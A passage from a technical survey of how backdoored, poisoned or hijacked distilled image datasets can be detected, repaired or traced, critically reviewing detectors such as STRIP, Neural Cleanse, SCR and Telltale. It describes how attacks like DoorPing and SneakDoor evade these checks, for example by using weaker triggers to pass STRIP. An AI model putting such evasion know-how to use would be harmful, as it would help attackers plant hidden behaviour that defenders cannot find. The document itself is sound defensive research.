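The closest test on hijacking comes from federated learning, in which many clients train one shared model without exchanging their data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning*, describe an attacker who takes part honestly in training and adds a perturbation, called a cloak, to each query. The cloak moves the query's features towards those of one of the model's classes. Because the attacker never poisons the model, this is hijacking in a wider sense than the poisoning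 attacks of Salem and colleagues.

The attacker prepares one cloak for each class of the second task. Since the attacker does not know the class of a new query, they submit it once with every cloak. The matching cloak leads to the class that stands for the answer, while all the others lead to a spare class. The proposed defence looks for this pattern in a group of queries:

1. For each class, the model's owner generates an artificial input that the model assigns to the class with about 99% probability, and records its features as an anchor.
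2. The owner measures the straight-line distance from each query's features to each anchor.
3. If exactly one query in the group lies beyond a threshold from an anchor, the owner treats the whole group as a hijacking attempt.

The table gives the accuracy on the attacker's task without and with this defence.

| Original task and attacker's task | ResNet-18, without | ResNet-18, with | MobileNet-V2, without | MobileNet-V2, with |
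|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and MNIST | 92.8% | 11.6% | 59.0% | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-10 and GTSRB | 75.5% | 11.6% | 50.6% | 11.1% |
| TinyImageNet and MNIST | 79.8% | 10.7% | 61.6% | 10.1% |
| TinyImageNet and GTSRB | 67.3% | 10.4% | 58.1% | 10.9% |

The attacker's task had nine classes with CIFAR-10 and ten with TinyImageNet, so guessing would give 11.1% and 10%. The defence reduced the attack to about these levels in every case.

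These results assume that the owner receives all the cloaked copies of one query as a group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could send the copies at different times, and that ordinary queries would normally arrive in between. They also report no false positives, reasoning that the defence targets only such groups and does not affect the original task. This is doubtful, because a batch with nine photographs of trucks and one of a cat could also match the pattern if the trucks all lie close enough to the truck anchor.

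Their second defence shows why the false positive rate matters. It simplifies each input and rejects it if the model's output changes too much. With ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a strict threshold cut the attack's success rate to 12.2% but reduced clean accuracy from 88.0% to 57.4%. A lenient threshold kept clean accuracy at 86.4% but left the attack's success rate at 89.3%.

The anomaly test checks queries to a trained model, so it offers no direct evidence about poisoned training samples. An attacker who hijacks a model through its training data needs no cloaks and can submit each digit once without producing the pattern. A t-SNE plot in the same paper is more useful. It shows that, in the unpoisoned shared model, the features of uncloaked digits and CIFAR-10 photographs fell into separate regions, and that they overlapped once the attacker added the cloaks. A clean model's score might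 therefore flag an ordinary handwritten digit as out-of-distribution. A hijacked model's score for the same digit would be less reliable, because the model has learned to place the digit among its own classes.

### Clean references on ordinary backdoored data

Tests on large backdoored datasets show more clearly how trusted references can help check data. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on the suspect data, then passes both the suspect samples and 30 trusted images per class through it. The trusted images provide examples of features without the trigger.

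SCR first tries to rebuild each suspect feature vector $h_i$ from the trusted vectors $h_j^r$ of the same class:

$$r_i=h_i-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}h_j^r,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge0,\quad\sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1$$

The method chooses the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ separately for each sample to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original, with a small penalty on large weights. The residual $r_i$ is the part of the original vector that a mixture of clean images cannot reproduce. A large residual may just mean that the references don't cover an unusual clean image, so SCR looks for a shift that many residuals share.

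For each class, the method models the residuals as a mixture of two groups, one centred on zero and the other on a shift $u_c$. It examines samples only in classes whose shift is far larger than the median across classes. In those classes, it flags samples whose residuals extend unusually far in the direction of $u_c$, using the trusted images to set the threshold.

The table compares SCR with simplified versions of itself and with Beatrix, an earlier detector that compares an image's feature correlations with those of clean images. Each pair of numbers gives the true and false positive rates, in that order, averaged over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets.

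| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| SCR with the mean of all references | 90.5% / 0.6% | 77.5% / 0.0% | 44.4% / 0.0% |
| SCR with the mean of the five nearest references | 80.1% / 0.4% | 88.4% / 0.0% | 65.6% / 0.0% |
| SCR with the nearest reference only | 18.1% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| SCR with residual length instead of direction | 70.2% / 0.7% | 16.0% / 0.0% | 25.5% / 0.0% |
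| Beatrix | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% |

The simplified versions keep SCR's other steps, so they differ from the standard nearest-neighbour and distance detectors. But their results suggest that much of the information is in the shared direction, and that distance from clean data alone is a poor sign of poisoning, even when the suspect and trusted images are both ordinary photographs.

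Comparing classes was just as important. When SCR skipped that step and filtered every class, the false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. With the step, SCR flagged no class in any of the three unpoisoned datasets.

Unlike the 2023 tests on distilled sets, the retraining test includes a comparison with random removal. On CIFAR-10, removing the samples that SCR flagged cut average attack success to 0.5%. Removing the same number of random samples from the same classes left it at 93.6%, so the benefit came from choosing the right samples.

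It is unclear how much of this would carry over to distilled data. The reference set alone has three times as many images as a distilled CIFAR-10 set with ten images per class, and SCR became less accurate with very few references. Each class would also provide only ten residuals for estimating a direction in hundreds of dimensions.

SCR has one advantage over detectors that use only the suspect set. Its references stay fixed even if the payload reaches every sample in the target class, so the shift should remain visible. The tests on photographs partly support this. In three of the CIFAR-100 attacks, poisoned images made up more than 80% of the target class, and SCR still caught at least 99.4% of them. If distillation shifts all classes by a similar amount, comparing each class with the median class could cancel some of that shift, but the tests included no distilled data. Hijacking would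 be harder to detect because a payload in every class also raises the median. Yang and colleagues designed SCR for backdoors with one target class and list attacks with several targets as future work.

### The missing experiment

A useful test would start with many clean distilled sets for each distillation method, made from the same source data with different random starts. The sets should cover both optimised pixels and patches, at ten and fifty images per class. The experimenter would use some of the sets to choose the thresholds and the rest to measure false positives.

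The poisoned sets should come from the same data and methods. DoorPing, relax-trigger and InkDrop would cover different kinds of trigger, Poisoned Distillation would cover tampering with a finished set, and *Osmosis Distillation* would cover hijacking. Sets in which NaiveAttack's backdoor fails to survive distillation are a useful control, because a detector that flags them is responding to something other than a working backdoor. The experimenter should also test Camouflager samples before distillation, when clean and hijacking samples can be told apart individually.

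Maximum softmax probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours would each need a run with a model trained on trusted photographs and another with a model trained on the suspect set. The reference data should vary as well:

- Real photographs, with 30 per class as in the SCR tests and with the full training set.
- Clean distilled sets made by the same method as the suspect set.
- Clean distilled sets made by a different method, which a user may be more likely to have.

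Comparing the first two would show how many false alarms come from distillation itself. The third would show whether a user needs to know how the maker produced the set.

When every sample may carry part of the payload, the detector should judge whole sets, for instance by averaging the scores in each class and taking the worst average. The main result would be the share of poisoned sets it rejects at a fixed false positive rate, such as 5%. If a detector raises no false alarms on 20 clean sets, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence would take 59 clean sets with no false alarms.

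At least one attack should also include the detector's score in its own objective, since InkDrop already optimises something close to it. A clean CIFAR-10 set of 500 images takes about 20 minutes to distil at the speed Zhao and Bilen reported for distribution matching, so 60 sets would take about 20 hours on one graphics processor.

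## Checks made after training

A payload may leave no clear mark on the distilled images, but it still has to change how a network trained on them responds to some inputs. Some methods look for that change in the trained model or in the queries sent to it. Others skip detection and try to remove any payload the model may have learned.

### STRIP

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2019, exploits the fact that an ordinary trigger works on any image. If someone blends a photograph of a cat with one of a ship, a network usually becomes less sure of its answer. If the cat photograph contains a trigger, the network may keep giving the attacker's label whatever image lies over it. The method has four steps:

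1. Blend the incoming input $x$ with $N$ clean images, one at a time, to get blends $x_1,\dots,x_N$.
2. Record the probability $p_k(x_n)$ that the model gives to each class $k$ for each blend.
3. Compute the average entropy, which measures how spread out these probabilities are.
4. Reject the input if its entropy falls below a threshold.

$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k p_k(x_n)\log_2 p_k(x_n)$$

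The entropy is 1.49 bits if the model divides its probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among three classes, and 0.08 bits if it gives one class 0.99 and another 0.01. To set the threshold, the user measures the entropy of known clean inputs, fits a normal distribution to the results and picks a low percentile, such as the value that 1% of clean inputs should fall below.

### STRIP on distilled sets with a backdoor

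In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested STRIP in their 16 DoorPing settings, using 2,000 triggered and 2,000 clean test images and ten images for blending. STRIP rejected at most 2.3% of the clean images in any setting. It missed no more than 2.4% of the triggered images in 13 settings and 11% in another. No other detector in the study did nearly as well. In the remaining two settings, which used Fashion-MNIST and gradient matching with each of the two networks, STRIP missed every triggered image.

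DoorPing had a 100% success rate in both of those settings, so the misses were not due to a weak backdoor, but they may be due to STRIP's threshold. If the clean inputs had a mean entropy of 0.4 bits and a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold, set at the 1% point of the fitted normal distribution, would be 0.4 − 2.33 × 0.2 = −0.07. Entropy is never negative, so STRIP would reject nothing. This would match the reported results, in which STRIP accepted every image, triggered or clean. This explanation is a guess, because Liu and colleagues do not give the entropies, but a user can rule the problem out by checking that the threshold is positive.

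Liu and colleagues also tried to evade STRIP with DoorPing's triggers from earlier rounds of distillation, some of which are weaker than the final one. With one of these triggers, STRIP missed 59.5% of triggered inputs and the attack's success rate was 76.7%. They conclude that DoorPing can evade STRIP in practice, though the attack becomes somewhat less effective.

STRIP hinders an attacker more than the two rates suggest, because the attacker needs an input that both passes the filter and gets the wanted label. Between 36% and 60% of the inputs must have done both. The true figure is probably near the lower end, since an input whose trigger fails behaves like an ordinary image and should pass easily. STRIP would therefore have stopped many of the working inputs, though an attacker who can try several images will soon get one past it.

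Relax-trigger, the partly transparent overlay, is harder for STRIP to detect. When Chung and colleagues used STRIP to filter queries in 2023, on a CIFAR-10 set of 100 images, it reduced attack success only from 42.1% to 36.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 26.3% to 23.8%.

Clean accuracy fell by about a tenth of its original value, as it did in most of the reported results for this filter. A drop of this size would be expected if the filter rejected one clean input in ten and the test counted every rejection as an error. If so, the model itself is undamaged, and a different threshold would change the loss of accuracy. But the filter stopped only about 15% of the triggered inputs that would otherwise have succeeded, hardly more than its apparent false alarm rate. Relax-trigger contributes only 30% of each triggered image, and blending in another image weakens it further.

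Chung and colleagues also applied STRIP to the distilled images themselves and retrained the network without the images STRIP flagged. The table shows the results for relax-trigger.

| Distilled set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, after cleaning | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 42.1% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
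| CIFAR-10, 500 images | 90.9% | 83.4% | 34.0% | 34.3% |
| GTSRB, 430 images | 69.1% | 50.5% | 37.5% | 30.9% |
| GTSRB, 2,150 images | 65.3% | 63.8% | 75.4% | 72.4% |

Attack success fell substantially only on the smaller GTSRB set, where clean accuracy also fell. STRIP was designed for inputs whose trigger overrides the rest of the image. A distilled image may contain only traces of the trigger mixed with the features of its class, so there is little reason to expect unusually low entropy.

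### Why STRIP misses hijacking

A hijacking query has no trigger for STRIP to find. In the earlier example, the attacker submits an ordinary handwritten 3, which the hijacked model recognises by its strokes, much as it recognises a cat by its shape and fur. Blending a photograph over either image hides some of the features the model relies on, so the entropy should rise for both. Salem et al. and Shi et al. both reported that the entropies of hijacking and ordinary inputs overlapped. This overlap is weak evidence that hijacking is well hidden in general, because STRIP only looks for triggers.

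Searching the model for a trigger has the same limitation. Hijacking does not create a small patch that makes the model classify every image as "cat". The second task may also use every class, so no single class would stand out.

A user who suspects a particular second task can test for it. To look for digit recognition, for instance, the user would submit labelled digits and count how often each digit gets each answer. In a hijacked model, most 3s would get one answer and most 4s another. A clean model would also show some pattern, because digits of the same kind look alike, so the user should compare the results with those of a model trained on trusted data. The test is quick, but it can only find tasks that the user thinks to try.

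### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, starts from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. In a clean model, it should take a large change to make images of every kind look like cats. In a backdoored model, a small patch is enough for the attacker's target class. For each class $c$, the method searches for the smallest patch that works on a collection of clean images:

$$\min_{m,t}\;\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot t),\,c\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

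Here $t$ is the pattern, and the mask $m$ determines how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel of $x$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The loss $\ell$ is large when the model $f$ does not answer $c$, and the last term penalises large masks. The size of the resulting mask, $s_c=\lVert m\rVert_1$, is then comparable across classes through the anomaly index:

$$A_c=\frac{\lvert s_c-\operatorname{median}_j(s_j)\rvert}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{median}_i\lvert s_i-\operatorname{median}_j(s_j)\rvert}$$

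The denominator of the anomaly index estimates the ordinary spread in mask size between classes. The factor 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor if a class has an unusually small mask and an index above 2.

Suppose the ten classes have masks of size 8, 36, 40, 42, 44, 46, 48, 50, 54 and 60. The median is 45 and the median absolute deviation is 5, or 7.4 after multiplying by the standard factor of 1.4826, so the class with the smallest mask has an index of 37/7.4, or about 5. Now suppose the model is easy to fool in every class and the sizes are 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16 and 18. A backdoor whose mask has size 8 now has an index of only 0.9.

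The tests on distilled sets include two related methods, ABS and PIXEL. ABS (artificial brain stimulation) raises the activation of individual neurons to find any that push the output towards one class whatever the input. It then builds a trigger for each suspicious neuron and measures how often that trigger works. PIXEL, from 2022, reconstructs a trigger for each class as Neural Cleanse does, but it optimises the increase and decrease of each pixel directly instead of using a mask and a pattern.

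### Results for DoorPing and SneakDoor

In Liu and colleagues' tests, neither Neural Cleanse nor ABS detected DoorPing. Every Neural Cleanse index was below the threshold of 2, though the index reached 1.91 on SVHN with AlexNet and 1.90 on CIFAR-10 with ConvNet, both with gradient matching. ABS found no suspicious neuron in any model. Both methods should be well suited to detecting DoorPing, because Neural Cleanse searches for a single small patch and ABS searches for neurons like the one that DoorPing's patch activates.

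The second set of masks in the example suggests one reason for the low indices. Models trained on distilled data are often inaccurate. For example, the ConvNet trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 set from gradient matching had a clean accuracy of 31%. A small patch may be enough to change such a model's answer to almost any class, much like the accidental triggers in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. The attacker's class would then no longer stand out.

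The ABS result is harder to explain. The attack is designed to work through one neuron, yet ABS found no candidates, which may mean that its settings didn't suit these networks. Running ABS on the same architecture with a conventional backdoor would have shown whether it could find anything there.

The SneakDoor tests, published in March 2026, used four distillation methods on each dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest values for each dataset. The last column gives the success rate of the triggers that ABS built.

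| Dataset | Neural Cleanse index | PIXEL index | ABS trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.98 to 1.36 | 0.77 to 1.55 | 17% to 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 to 1.88 | 0.95 to 1.78 | 24% to 57% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.22 to 1.91 | 1.34 to 1.95 | 14% to 17% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that SneakDoor consistently evades these methods. This is unsurprising for Neural Cleanse, which looks for a single patch that works on all images, because SneakDoor's patterns differ from image to image and are meant for one source class. The description of the ABS results as uniformly low is less convincing, because a reconstructed trigger worked 57% of the time on CIFAR-10 with one distillation method. That result would be worth following up.

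Several indices in both studies lie just under 2, but an index of 1.9 is little evidence of a backdoor, because the smallest of ten values always lies some way below the median. If the mask sizes of a clean ten-class model followed a normal distribution with a known median and spread, the smallest would have an index above 2 in about 21% of models and above 1.8 in about 31%. Lowering the threshold to 1.8 would have caught a few of the poisoned models but caused many more false alarms.

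Neither set of results includes models trained on clean distilled data, so nobody can tell from them whether the poisoned models score higher than clean ones. This comparison would take fairly little compute, because each model needs only a few hundred training images.

### Cleaning the queries

A defender who cannot detect a payload may still be able to disable it. A de-noising autoencoder is a network trained to remove added noise from images. If every query passes through it before reaching the classifier, it may remove a small trigger along with the noise. The table gives some of Liu and colleagues' results for DoorPing.

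| Dataset, network and distillation method | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet, gradient matching | 100% | 1.3% | 36.4% | 34.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet, gradient matching | 100% | 0% | 30.8% | 28.7% |
| STL-10, AlexNet, gradient matching | 81.1% | 0% | 31.7% | 29.7% |
| SVHN, ConvNet, gradient matching | 100% | 85.7% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
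| CIFAR-10, AlexNet, 2018 method | 99.9% | 0% | 63.5% | 26.4% |
| STL-10, ConvNet, 2018 method | 100% | 100% | 37.1% | 28.3% |

Liu and colleagues see a clear trade-off between removing the backdoor and keeping accuracy, which holds for the CIFAR-10 set from the 2018 method, where accuracy fell by 37 points. In the first three rows, however, the autoencoder removed almost the whole backdoor and accuracy fell by only about two points, which is a good result. These models were not very accurate to begin with, and they may have relied on coarse features that survive smoothing. The autoencoder is also unreliable, since it failed on SVHN and STL-10, and a user without triggered inputs cannot test whether it has worked.

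A de-trigger autoencoder learns to remove one trigger, so the defender has to know that trigger's pattern and position in advance. This is unrealistic, especially against DoorPing, which has many usable triggers. The de-trigger autoencoder also left the DoorPing models with clean accuracy between 10% and 57%, and in most settings it reduced accuracy more than the ordinary autoencoder did.

### Repairing the model

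Neural attention distillation, or NAD, fine-tunes the suspect model on a small amount of trusted data while a clean "teacher" network guides its inner layers. Liu and colleagues used 5% of the clean data and a teacher trained on the full clean dataset. Each repaired model then gave every input the same label. Clean accuracy was therefore about 10% or lower, and the attack's success rate was 100% if that label was the attacker's and 0% otherwise. They conclude that NAD is not effective against DoorPing, but the fine-tuning itself probably failed, since 2,500 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs should be enough to train a network to do better than chance.

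NAD worked much better in Chung and colleagues' tests. They trained a ResNet on a GTSRB set of 430 images poisoned with simple-trigger, here a 16×16 white square. NAD cut attack success from 84% to 0.1% and raised clean accuracy from 38% to 94%. Chung and colleagues group these results with those for CIFAR-10, where they judge the defences ineffective, but these figures show that NAD succeeded on GTSRB. Most of the repaired model's accuracy must have come from the trusted data and the teacher, and someone who has those hardly needs the distilled set.

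Relax-trigger was harder to remove. On the GTSRB set of the same size, it kept more than 70% of its original success rate after NAD. On CIFAR-10 with 100 images, NAD cut attack success from 42% to 22%, and clean accuracy rose from 26% to 32%.

Chung and colleagues also tested fine-pruning and anti-backdoor learning. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that a backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes the rest. Anti-backdoor learning picks out the samples the network learns fastest and trains it to forget them. On the same CIFAR-10 set, fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy to 16% and anti-backdoor learning reduced it to 14%. Attack success averaged 34% after fine-pruning, with a standard deviation of 38 points, and rose to 73% after anti-backdoor learning.

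The rise in attack success rate does not necessarily mean that the backdoor became stronger. A model with 14% accuracy on ten classes may give the same label to most inputs, and the success rate will be high if that label is the attacker's target. Anti-backdoor learning also treats fast learning as a sign of poisoning, which is unreliable for distilled data because the maker optimises every sample to teach a network quickly.

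### Pruning and defensive retraining against SneakDoor

Yang and colleagues tested two newer repair methods on SneakDoor. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) makes the model unlearn clean data and then recover it, and uses the difference to find and delete neurons that probably serve a backdoor. With the proactive defensive backdoor (PDB), the user instead plants their own backdoor during training and then adds its trigger to every query to override the attacker's.

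The paper calls RNP and PDB dataset-level defences, although neither filters any samples. RNP edits a trained model, and PDB adds samples during training, so a user cannot learn from either method which distilled images are poisoned, or whether any are. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

| Dataset and distillation method | No defence | RNP | PDB |
|---|---|---|---|
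| CIFAR-10, distribution matching | 62.6% / 98.9% | 23.3% / 54.9% | 13.9% / 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 53.7% / 99.6% | 38.7% / 13.4% | 10.0% / 0% |
| STL-10, distribution matching | 59.8% / 97.3% | 27.9% / 6.3% | 47.2% / 4.3% |
| STL-10, gradient matching | 56.5% / 99.8% | 39.6% / 89.6% | 11.5% / 1.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, distribution matching | 50.3% / 100% | 27.0% / 6.0% | 10.3% / 0% |
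| Tiny-ImageNet, gradient matching | 43.2% / 100% | 24.5% / 2.0% | 5.7% / 0% |

RNP often failed to suppress the attack, although Yang and colleagues say that both methods suppress it with a large loss of accuracy. RNP left attack success above 50% in seven of the 12 combinations of dataset and distillation method. On CIFAR-10 with a distillation method that matches attention maps, it lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but left attack success at 98.5%, so it had probably deleted the wrong neurons.

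PDB brought attack success to 16% or less in 11 of the 12 cases, but it left clean accuracy below 15% in nine. A model that has lost nearly all its ability will usually fail to follow the attacker's trigger too. A user might accept only the result for STL-10 with distribution matching, where PDB removed most of the backdoor and lowered accuracy by 13 points. PDB was designed for large datasets, in which a network has thousands of ordinary images to learn from alongside the defensive backdoor. A few hundred distilled images may be too few to teach the ordinary task once the extra samples compete with them.

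### Private training and dilution against hijacking

Private training limits what a model can learn from any single sample by capping each sample's contribution to the gradient and adding random noise to the total at every step. Shi and colleagues tried it against their hijacked sets. A given amount of noise should reduce clean accuracy much more with a distilled set than with a large dataset, because a distilled set has fewer samples whose combined contributions can outweigh the noise.

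The cap also works best when only a few samples carry the payload. If every distilled image carries both tasks, the algorithm limits both in the same way. It may weaken the hijacking task, but it would weaken the original task too, unless the hijacking task is harder to learn.

Shi and colleagues' threat model lets the victim alter the downloaded set, so the victim could also dilute it with trusted real images. Adding 4,500 photographs to 500 distilled images reduces the distilled share to 10%. But photographs of cats and ships do not contradict the learned link between a handwritten 3 and the label "cat", so the model is unlikely to unlearn it. The distilled images also lose some of their advantage, because their maker optimised them for use without other data. Enough real data would eventually make the model lose the second task, but with that much, the victim could train on the real data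 alone.

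## Dataset forensics: tracing behaviour back to samples

Checks on a trained model may show that something is wrong without showing which data caused it. Dataset forensics is the search for the samples responsible, starting from a particular misbehaviour or an irregularity during training. Finding them helps clean the data and can help identify who supplied it. These methods were tested on ordinary training sets, so conclusions about distilled data are inferences.

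### Traceback after an incident

Suppose someone notices that a deployed model read a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, trace such an event to the poisoned training data behind it. The investigator needs the exact input, the wrong answer, the model and all of its training data. Trying every subset of the data is impossible, so the method eliminates innocent samples in groups:

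1. Cluster the training samples by their effect on the model's parameters.
2. Make the model unlearn a cluster, which takes much less computation than retraining without it.
3. If the misclassification does not depend on that cluster, set the cluster aside as innocent.
4. Cluster the remaining samples again and repeat until only those responsible are left.

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks on image and malware classifiers, three with altered labels and three with correct ones. They report precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8%. Precision is the share of blamed samples that are really poisoned, and recall is the true positive rate. At those rates, a search for 500 poisoned samples would find about 484 of them and wrongly blame about 8 clean ones. Precision matters more here than in a filter because the result may lead to an accusation. They also adapted four existing defences to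 the same task, including spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse. These had some success against simple attacks but failed on stronger ones.

Later work by Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, extends the idea to finding the participants who poisoned a jointly trained model.

With a distilled set, an investigator could retrain without each cluster in turn instead of using the unlearning shortcut, but the result would be hard to interpret. If the "cat" class has ten images and all ten are removed, the retrained model can't learn to predict "cat", so the misclassification disappears whether or not those images carried a trigger. In a large dataset, thousands of clean cat images would remain, so the model could still learn the label.

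Shan and colleagues also assume that the attacker poisons at most half of the training data and controls no other part of training. DoorPing can meet the first condition because it affects one class in ten. *Osmosis Distillation* may not meet it, because every sample may carry part of the second task, which would leave no innocent samples to eliminate.

Correctly tracing a model's behaviour to particular distilled samples may not help a user much in working out who is to blame, because all the samples come from the same maker. It would help an honest maker who had unknowingly distilled poisoned data, but it wouldn't identify the poisoned source images, because each distilled image depends on many source images. The maker could instead train a model on the source images, check whether the same trigger works on that model, and run the traceback on those images.

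Tracing can begin only after someone notices a misbehaviour. Models trained on distilled sets often make so many ordinary mistakes that one more attracts no attention. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that low accuracy can cause a misclassification without any poisoning. Hijacking is even harder to notice, because only the attacker sees the model label a handwritten 3 as "cat", and the attacker wants that label. The model's owner might become suspicious if someone reads the logs and finds them full of handwritten digits.

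### Leave-one-out retraining

A more direct way to measure a sample's responsibility is to train without it. Let $b(S)$ be the behaviour of a network trained on the set $S$, such as the success rate of a known trigger. The leave-one-out effect of sample $i$ is

$$\Delta_i=b(S)-b(S\setminus\{i\})$$

Leave-one-out retraining on a distilled set of 100 images takes 101 runs, one with the full set and one with each image left out. If each run makes 1,000 passes over the images, the 101 runs process about 10 million images in total, as many as one ordinary run of 200 passes over CIFAR-10. Such a run took a median of 56 minutes in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. Leaving out each CIFAR-10 image in turn would take 50,001 of these runs, or more than five years at that speed.

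A single run per image is not enough, because results also vary with the random starting weights. Suppose the success rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. With ten runs for each set, or 1,010 in all, the largest of the 100 measured effects would still average about 4 points even if no image mattered. This many runs is feasible, and it would expose a single image responsible for most of a backdoor's effect.

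Redundancy is a more serious obstacle. Suppose all ten cat images in a set of 100 images carry a trigger, and any five of them are enough to teach it. Every leave-one-out effect is then zero, and removing any of the 4,950 possible pairs has no effect either. The backdoor fails only when six or more cat images are missing, and nobody can search all of the roughly $10^{30}$ subsets for such a combination.

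Random subsets handle this case better. In each run, the investigator includes each image independently with 50% probability. In the example, the backdoor works in about 75% of the runs that include a given cat image and 50% of those that don't. With 1,000 runs, the chance error in that difference is only about 3 percentage points, so all ten carriers would stand out. This takes about as much compute as repeating leave-one-out ten times.

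Clean cat images would also stand out to some extent, because the model needs them to learn the label. To test whether the cat images carry the trigger, the investigator can replace all ten with trusted images of cats and retrain. The model can still learn the label from the replacements, so if it recognises cats but the trigger stops working, the original images probably carried the trigger. Ten classes need only ten swaps, plus repeats. In a hijacked set, each swap should mainly damage the part of the second task assigned to that class, so no single class would account for the whole task.

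These experiments all need a behaviour to measure. A user who lacks the trigger or does not know the second task can only measure clean accuracy. That would rank the images by how useful they are for the original task, which does not show whether they carry a payload.

### Influence estimates

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. For a training sample $z_i$ and a test input $x$, the estimate of how much the loss on $x$ would rise if $z_i$ were missing is

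$$I(z_i,x)=\frac{1}{n}\nabla_\theta\ell(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of training samples and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The estimate is large when both gradients point the same way, after allowing for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. It relies on a linear approximation that works for simple models but often poorly for deep networks.

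When Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace a simple patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, precision and recall were both below 69%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They attribute the poor accuracy to the group effect, in which poisoned samples have a combined effect but each one contributes little alone.

Influence estimates approximate how removing a sample would change the model, without retraining it. They are unnecessary for a distilled set, because retraining on so few samples is quick even when repeated a hundred times. They also share leave-one-out's difficulty with redundant samples, where removing one has little effect because the others make up for it.

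### Traces in the training record

Forensics can also start without an incident, by examining how a network learns each sample. Anti-backdoor learning is based on the assumption that networks learn poisoned samples fastest. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption is unreliable. On CIFAR-10, poisoned samples had a lower loss than clean ones when the trigger worked on every class, but often a higher loss when it worked on only one. With Narcissus, an attack that keeps the labels correct, poisoned samples always had a higher loss.

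Their detector, Telltale, therefore compares the full records instead of looking for low or high losses:

1. Train a network in the usual way and record the loss of every sample after each pass over the data.
2. Discard the record up to the point where the loss on validation data levels off, because the two kinds of sample differ more clearly afterwards.
3. Compress what remains of each record into a short vector, using a recurrent network trained on these records.
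4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the vector by the amplitudes and phases of a set of waves.
5. Cluster the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions without being told how many groups to find.

In four CIFAR-10 runs of 120 passes each, step 2 kept only about the last 25 to 34 passes. The choice of clustering algorithm affects how much clean data the method flags. With k-means instead of DBSCAN, it flagged 51% of an unpoisoned dataset.

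| Data and attack | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, slight warping of the image | 97.3% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger for one source class | 97.6% | 0.45% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 95.3% | 1.97% |
| Recordings of spoken digits, burst of noise | 94.7% | 0.27% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | – | 1.24% |

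The abstract gives 95.52% as the lowest detection rate and 0.61% as the highest false positive rate across all evaluations, but the last three rows each fall outside one of these limits. The results are still strong. Telltale missed only one of the 25 images poisoned by Narcissus. It also found 95% of the Adaptive-Blend images, whereas the clustering and spectral detectors that Qi and colleagues tested removed at most 13%.

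It is less clear why the method works. The Fourier transform acts on compressed vectors whose entries are not successive moments in training, so the waves may not correspond to any oscillation in the loss. Without the transform, detection fell to 83% and false positives rose to 40%. But the transform also changes the scale of the distances, and Gao and colleagues report one clustering radius for all their experiments, so part of the gain may come from the change in scale.

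The smallest training set in these tests had 4,113 images. In another test, Telltale found 99.5% of the 250 poisoned images in a set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. A set of 100 distilled images would give the recurrent network very few records to learn from. But a user could train hundreds of networks on such a small set and average each image's losses, which would remove much of the random variation.

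Averaging doesn't help without a clean majority to compare against. If all ten images of a class carry a payload, their records may differ from those of other classes, but so may the records of a clean class that is harder to learn. If every image in the set carries part of a second task, the records may form one group, which Telltale would treat as a sign of clean data. Records from clean sets made by the same method would provide a comparison.

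### Audits that start from verified examples

A detector with a few samples of known status can avoid assuming that most of the data are clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 verified CIFAR-10 images by default, with 20 clean ones, two from each class, and two confirmed poisons. These are too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares the remaining images with them directly.

It first trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 classes, so that images with the same label lie close together. For a suspect image with features $z_i$, it then computes a weighted share of the verified poisons:

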